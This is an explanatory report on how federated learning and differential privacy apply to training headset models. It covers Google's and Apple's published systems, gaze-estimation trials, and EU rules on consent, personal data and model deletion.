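Suppose a headset maker trains a model on a million wearers and finds that 60% of people who reach for objects in a certain way have a tremor disorder, compared with 5% of wearers overall. The pattern would appear with or without any particular person's data, so differentially private training can reveal it even with a very small ε. An app that detects this way of reaching in a new wearer can then raise its estimate of the chance that they have the disorder from 5% to 60%.

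Mühlhoff's objection to privacy promises is based on cases like this, and the mathematics supports that part of it. Adding enough noise to hide the pattern would also make the model useless for legitimate purposes, such as warning people who want to know about a tremor. The app makes its inference using the model and the wearer's live movements, and differential privacy in training doesn't restrict access to either. Refusing to contribute recordings wouldn't have protected the wearer, because the model would have been almost the same without them.

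## Federated training in products and headset trials

Google and Apple have trained models on their customers' phones for years, and their papers show which protections they use. Apple makes a headset and Google makes headset software, so these phone systems are a likely starting point for federated training on headsets.

### Google's keyboard

The best-documented system trains language models for Gboard, Google's phone keyboard. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes more than 20 models that suggest words or correct typing. All were trained with differential privacy, with at least 6,500 phones in each round. For the seven models that rank possible words as someone types, ε ranged from 5.13 to 9.56.

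Only two models also used secure aggregation, which made training notably slower. For the others, the server had access to each phone's update before it added the noise, so the guarantee applied only to the finished model. The guarantee also covered each device separately, so someone who used Gboard on both a phone and a tablet had weaker protection.

The strength of the guarantee depended on how many people typed in a language. Xu and colleagues mainly report a related measure, ρ (rho), which gives an upper limit on ε:

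ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ))

A word-suggestion model for Brazilian Portuguese had a ρ of 0.45, or an ε of at most 6.9 at the paper's δ of one in ten billion. The model for European Portuguese had a ρ of 1.86, or an ε of at most 15 at the same δ, even though it trained for far fewer rounds. Google estimated that 16.6 million phones were available for the first model and 830,000 for the second, and each phone has to take part more often when the population is small.

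This is a problem for headsets. If a maker with 100,000 active headsets ran 1,000 training rounds with 6,500 headsets in each, every headset would have to take part about 65 times. No phone contributed to one of these Gboard models more than eight times. Smaller rounds would reduce the repetition but leave more noise in each average.

### Speech models on phones

Google has also used federated learning to train the model that detects "Hey Google". Hard, Partridge and colleagues (2022), in *Production federated keyword spotting via distillation, filtering, and joint federated-centralized training*, report that nearly 300,000 phones checked in each day and each training round used 400 of them. The phones' owners had agreed to store recordings on the phone to improve Google's speech technology. A typical phone held 175 clips, averaging 1.7 seconds each, and deleted them after 63 days.

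The paper describes neither secure aggregation nor differential privacy. Phones did clip their updates, but clipping without added noise provides no differential privacy guarantee. Each phone took up to 640 training steps before sending its update. This makes reconstruction much harder than in the one-step experiment by Li and colleagues, but traits such as accent could still leak.

Phones stored a clip when the assistant started and when it nearly started. Some of the clips from near-starts probably came from visitors who had never consented. Google's server already checked some clips with a stronger model while people were using the assistant, so federated training didn't keep every recording on the phone.

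*Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (Paulik, Seigel and colleagues, 2021) describes Apple's system. Devices whose owners have opted in add noise to each model update and encrypt it. Apple's server decrypts the updates in memory, averages them and adds more noise. The system doesn't use secure aggregation, and the paper gives no value for ε. The encryption protects stored updates if they are stolen, but Apple can still decrypt them because its server holds the key.

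Much of Apple's system uses federated tuning, in which each device tries different settings on its own data and reports how well they worked, instead of sending model updates. Apple used it to choose about 30 settings that control how speech recognition learns from a person's contacts, searches and frequently visited addresses. In a test on requests that used this personal vocabulary, the word error rate fell from 24.4% to 20.1%.

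A score for each group of settings can hold much less private information than an update with millions of numbers. A headset maker could, for example, use the same method to decide how strongly to smooth gaze estimates. The scores still depend on the wearer's data, so they aren't automatically anonymous.

An earlier Apple project shows how federated learning can lead a company to use data it wouldn't otherwise collect. *Improving on-device speaker verification using federated learning with privacy* (Granqvist, Seigel and colleagues, 2020) describes training a model to predict personal characteristics from the phrase that wakes the assistant. The correct labels were on users' devices and too sensitive to upload, so Apple trained the model there, with 5,000 devices in each round. It then used the model's predictions to improve its speaker recogniser, whose equal error rate fell from 10.1% to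 9.5%.

The purpose was harmless, since the recogniser only has to reject people who aren't the owner. But critics such as Mühlhoff worry about this mechanism, because a promise of privacy made it acceptable to build a classifier of sensitive traits.

The privacy figures come from simulations with 300 devices per round and an assumed population of 100 million. The finished model had an ε of 2, but a single update had an ε of 25.7, which is too weak on its own to rule out near-certain inferences about the user's data. Granqvist and colleagues argue that mixing updates from many anonymous users makes the real protection stronger, but this doesn't hold against anyone who can see which device sent which update. Giving each update an ε of 2 instead reduced accuracy from 94.1% to 82.1%.

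### Moving training into secure hardware

In September 2026, Google described a system that no longer computes updates on the phone. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works.

1. The phone checks a public log that lists exactly which programs may process its data.
2. It encrypts the training data themselves, not a gradient, and uploads them.
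3. A key service, which also runs in secure hardware, releases the decryption key only to the listed programs.
4. Those programs train the model in secure hardware and release only results that contain the promised noise.

Anyone can read the programs and check that they add the noise, which outsiders couldn't do when ordinary Google servers added it.

Having all the data at the start also lets the program space out each phone's contributions. In a comparison of two English models, no phone took part more than three times in 5,000 rounds, down from eight under the old system. In a live test with 3.5 million devices per group, a model with a ρ of 0.215 performed about as well as the existing one, which had a ρ of 0.641. With the same δ as before, the upper limit on ε falls from 8.3 to 4.7. Someone who initially thought there was a 1% chance that a particular phone took part could become at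 most 52% certain, compared with 98% before.

This isn't federated learning by the usual definition, because the training data leave the device. Google still uses the term because its researchers redefined it in 2024 around users' control over their data. Attacks on individual updates no longer work, because the operator never sees one. But someone who broke into the secure hardware would get the original data, which is worse than getting an update, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current hardware has known security limitations. On a headset, this design could mean uploading the eye images that the Quest Pro now deletes immediately.

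Google moved to this design in stages. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version that collects statistics about how people use generative AI. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) reports that Google also used secure hardware to find words missing from Gboard's vocabulary, but still describes model training as a promising next step.

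### What headset makers have said

No headset maker appears to have said publicly that it trains gaze, voice or body models on headsets with federated learning. Apple has trained voice models with federated learning, but the two papers describing this work came out before the Vision Pro. Its more recent work on Apple Intelligence combines differential privacy with synthetic data, and Apple describes using this method to improve email features. Google's published federated systems run on phones, and Samsung appears to have published nothing about federated training for the Galaxy XR.

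Daly and colleagues describe Papaya, a federated system at Meta in which devices compute updates and secure hardware adds them up. They don't connect it to Quest headsets. Meta's *The Magic Under the Hood* says the company built special hardware to collect training data for body tracking.

Companies don't have to publish their training methods, so some may use federated training without disclosing it. But collecting data with special equipment has a practical advantage, because the equipment can measure the true position of a leg that the headset's cameras can't see. An ordinary wearer's headset can't provide that measurement for training.

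### Trials on gaze and headset data

Researchers have tried federated training on data closer to a headset's, though mostly in simulations. In *Federated Learning for Appearance-based Gaze Estimation in the Wild* (2022), Elfares, Hu and colleagues used real eye images that 15 people had recorded on laptops, and treated each person as a client. With basic federated averaging, the model's gaze estimates for new people were off by 10.63 degrees on average.

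People's updates differed so much that averaging them worked poorly. The researchers therefore had the server treat the average update as a gradient and apply it with Adam, a training method that uses earlier rounds to adjust the step for each weight. This reduced the error to 8.95 degrees, 15.8% lower than with basic averaging. Models that each trained on only one person's images had an average error of 9.10 degrees, so basic averaging was worse than training separately, and the improved method was only 0.15 degrees better.

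The 2022 study didn't test for leakage and acknowledges that federated learning offers no provable guarantee. Two years later, some of the same researchers showed in *PrivatEyes* that individual updates do leak.

Feng, Maeda and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Federated Learning for Egocentric Video Gaze Estimation with Comprehensive Parameter Freezing*, trained a model to predict where someone is looking from video of the scene in front of them. They divided real recordings among five simulated clients. On one dataset, basic averaging reached an F1 of 18, clients that trained alone reached 30, and their method reached 40. On the other dataset, the scores were 13, 21 and 30, respectively.

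In the new method, each client keeps the weights that change most during training and shares the rest. This might reduce leakage, because the server never receives the latest values of the weights that adapt most to one person. The researchers assumed the training was private and didn't test that assumption. Each client also reveals to the server which weights it keeps, and that pattern might help identify someone.

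*Privacy-Aware Federated Learning for Intelligent XR Systems at the Wireless Edge* (Regalado and Han, New Jersey Institute of Technology, 2025) compares federated training with sending all data to a central server, using simulated data for gesture recognition and avatar personalisation. It reports that federated training greatly reduced exposure to inference attacks, but the abstract gives no figure. Some reduction is to be expected, because the central server receives the raw data.

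Only one of these trials ran the training on headsets. In *Privacy and Performance in Virtual Reality*, Flores-Martin, Díaz-Barrancas and colleagues used three generations of Meta Quest at the University of Extremadura and a nearby supercomputing centre. The headsets trained a model to recognise handwritten digits from a standard public dataset while displaying a virtual classroom. This used only about 2% more battery than displaying the classroom alone, which suggests that a headset can train a small model while someone is wearing it.

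But the headsets trained one after another, each starting from the previous one's model, and accuracy rose from 35% to 55% to 85%. The researchers left the cloud system for combining models to future work. With private data, this method would expose each headset's exact model to the next headset, without other people's updates mixed in to mask it.

The European project FAMILIAR, which ran from January 2022 to September 2025, built federated learning into mixed-reality tools for industry. The project's four uses included setting up 3D-printing robots and warning drivers about hidden pedestrians, but none involved gaze or voice models. Devices exchanged models directly with one another, and ITEA's *Privacy-preserving solutions for federated machine learning* says this maintains privacy without a central server. Removing the server removes the one party that could see every update, but whoever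 controls a device can study the models it receives from others. One partner has sold 160 mixed-reality systems based on the project's work, though ITEA doesn't say that they use federated training.

| Trial | Data | Clients | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elfares and colleagues | Real eye images | 15, simulated | Assumed, then disproved by *PrivatEyes* |
| Feng and colleagues | Real first-person video and gaze | 5, simulated | Assumed |
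| Regalado and Han | Simulated gestures and avatars | Not in the abstract | Reported as better, without figures |
| Flores-Martin and colleagues | Public handwritten digits | 3 headsets, one after another | Assumed |
| FAMILIAR | Simulated and physical industrial data | Not reported | Assumed |

A shortage of suitable data may explain why researchers rely on substitutes. *Multi-Modal Multi-Task Federated Foundation Models for Next-Generation Extended Reality Systems* (2025) lists federated XR simulators and long-term records of gaze, sound and body signals among the resources the field still needs.

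### When updates and models are personal data

A headset maker usually knows which device sent an update, so an individual update will often count as personal data under the GDPR.

In September 2025, the EU's highest court held that data without names can be personal for one company but not for another, depending on whether each can identify the people in it. The ruling should favour designs like *PrivatEyes*, which split updates among independent servers, because the share each server receives reveals nothing about the wearer on its own.

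Regulators have taken different views on whether a trained model contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that large language models don't store personal data. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which represents the EU's national regulators, took a stricter view of AI models in general. It said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting those data, or of obtaining them through queries, is insignificant. The board expects companies to test their models against attacks such as membership inference and reconstruction, but it set no required ε for differential privacy.

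By that standard, a voice generator that can closely imitate particular wearers would probably count as personal data, while a hand tracker trained on a million people with strong differential privacy probably wouldn't. California's privacy law has similarly covered AI systems that can output personal information since January 2025.

### Consent and deletion after training

A headset maker needs a legal basis even if recordings stay on the headset, because the maker still decides why and how the headset uses them. A separate EU rule, best known for cookie banners, generally requires consent before a company reads information from someone's device, unless doing so is strictly necessary for a service the person requested. Federated updates fit the European Data Protection Board's 2024 description of what this rule covers, which includes results computed on the device and sent back over a network.

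Wearers can withdraw consent at any time, but withdrawal doesn't make earlier training unlawful. The headset has to stop training on their data, and the maker usually has to delete any recordings kept for that purpose. Apple's system automatically empties its store of training data when someone opts out, but the person's earlier updates have already changed the model.

Subtracting an old update doesn't undo its effects. Suppose a wearer's update raises a weight from 1.0 to 1.1, and in the next round everyone else's updates move it halfway to 2, which gives 1.55. Subtracting the wearer's 0.1 leaves 1.45, but without the wearer the weight would have gone from 1.0 to 1.5. With secure aggregation, the server can't do the subtraction, because it never had access to the wearer's individual update.

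The maker could go back to the model from before the wearer joined and repeat the training without that person's data. In ordinary federated learning, thousands of other headsets would have to train again, and many would have deleted the recordings they used. Google's secure-hardware design makes retraining easier as long as the uploaded data haven't expired. But releasing a second model uses up more of everyone else's privacy budget, and someone who compares the two models may learn something about the person who left.

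The GDPR gives nobody a right to have their influence removed from an anonymous model. The right to erasure may apply to a model that isn't anonymous, but regulators haven't settled how a company should prove that it has removed one person's influence. Differential privacy partly addresses this by limiting each person's influence, but the ε values of 5 to 10 published for Gboard are too high to show on their own that this influence was negligible.

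Regulators have more often ordered companies to delete whole models. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app Everalbum delete face-recognition models built from its users' photos, after accusing it of misleading people about the feature. The European board says that authorities can also order a company to erase a model it developed by unlawfully using personal data. A headset maker with a misleading consent screen could therefore have to delete its whole model, including what the model had learned from wearers who didn't object.
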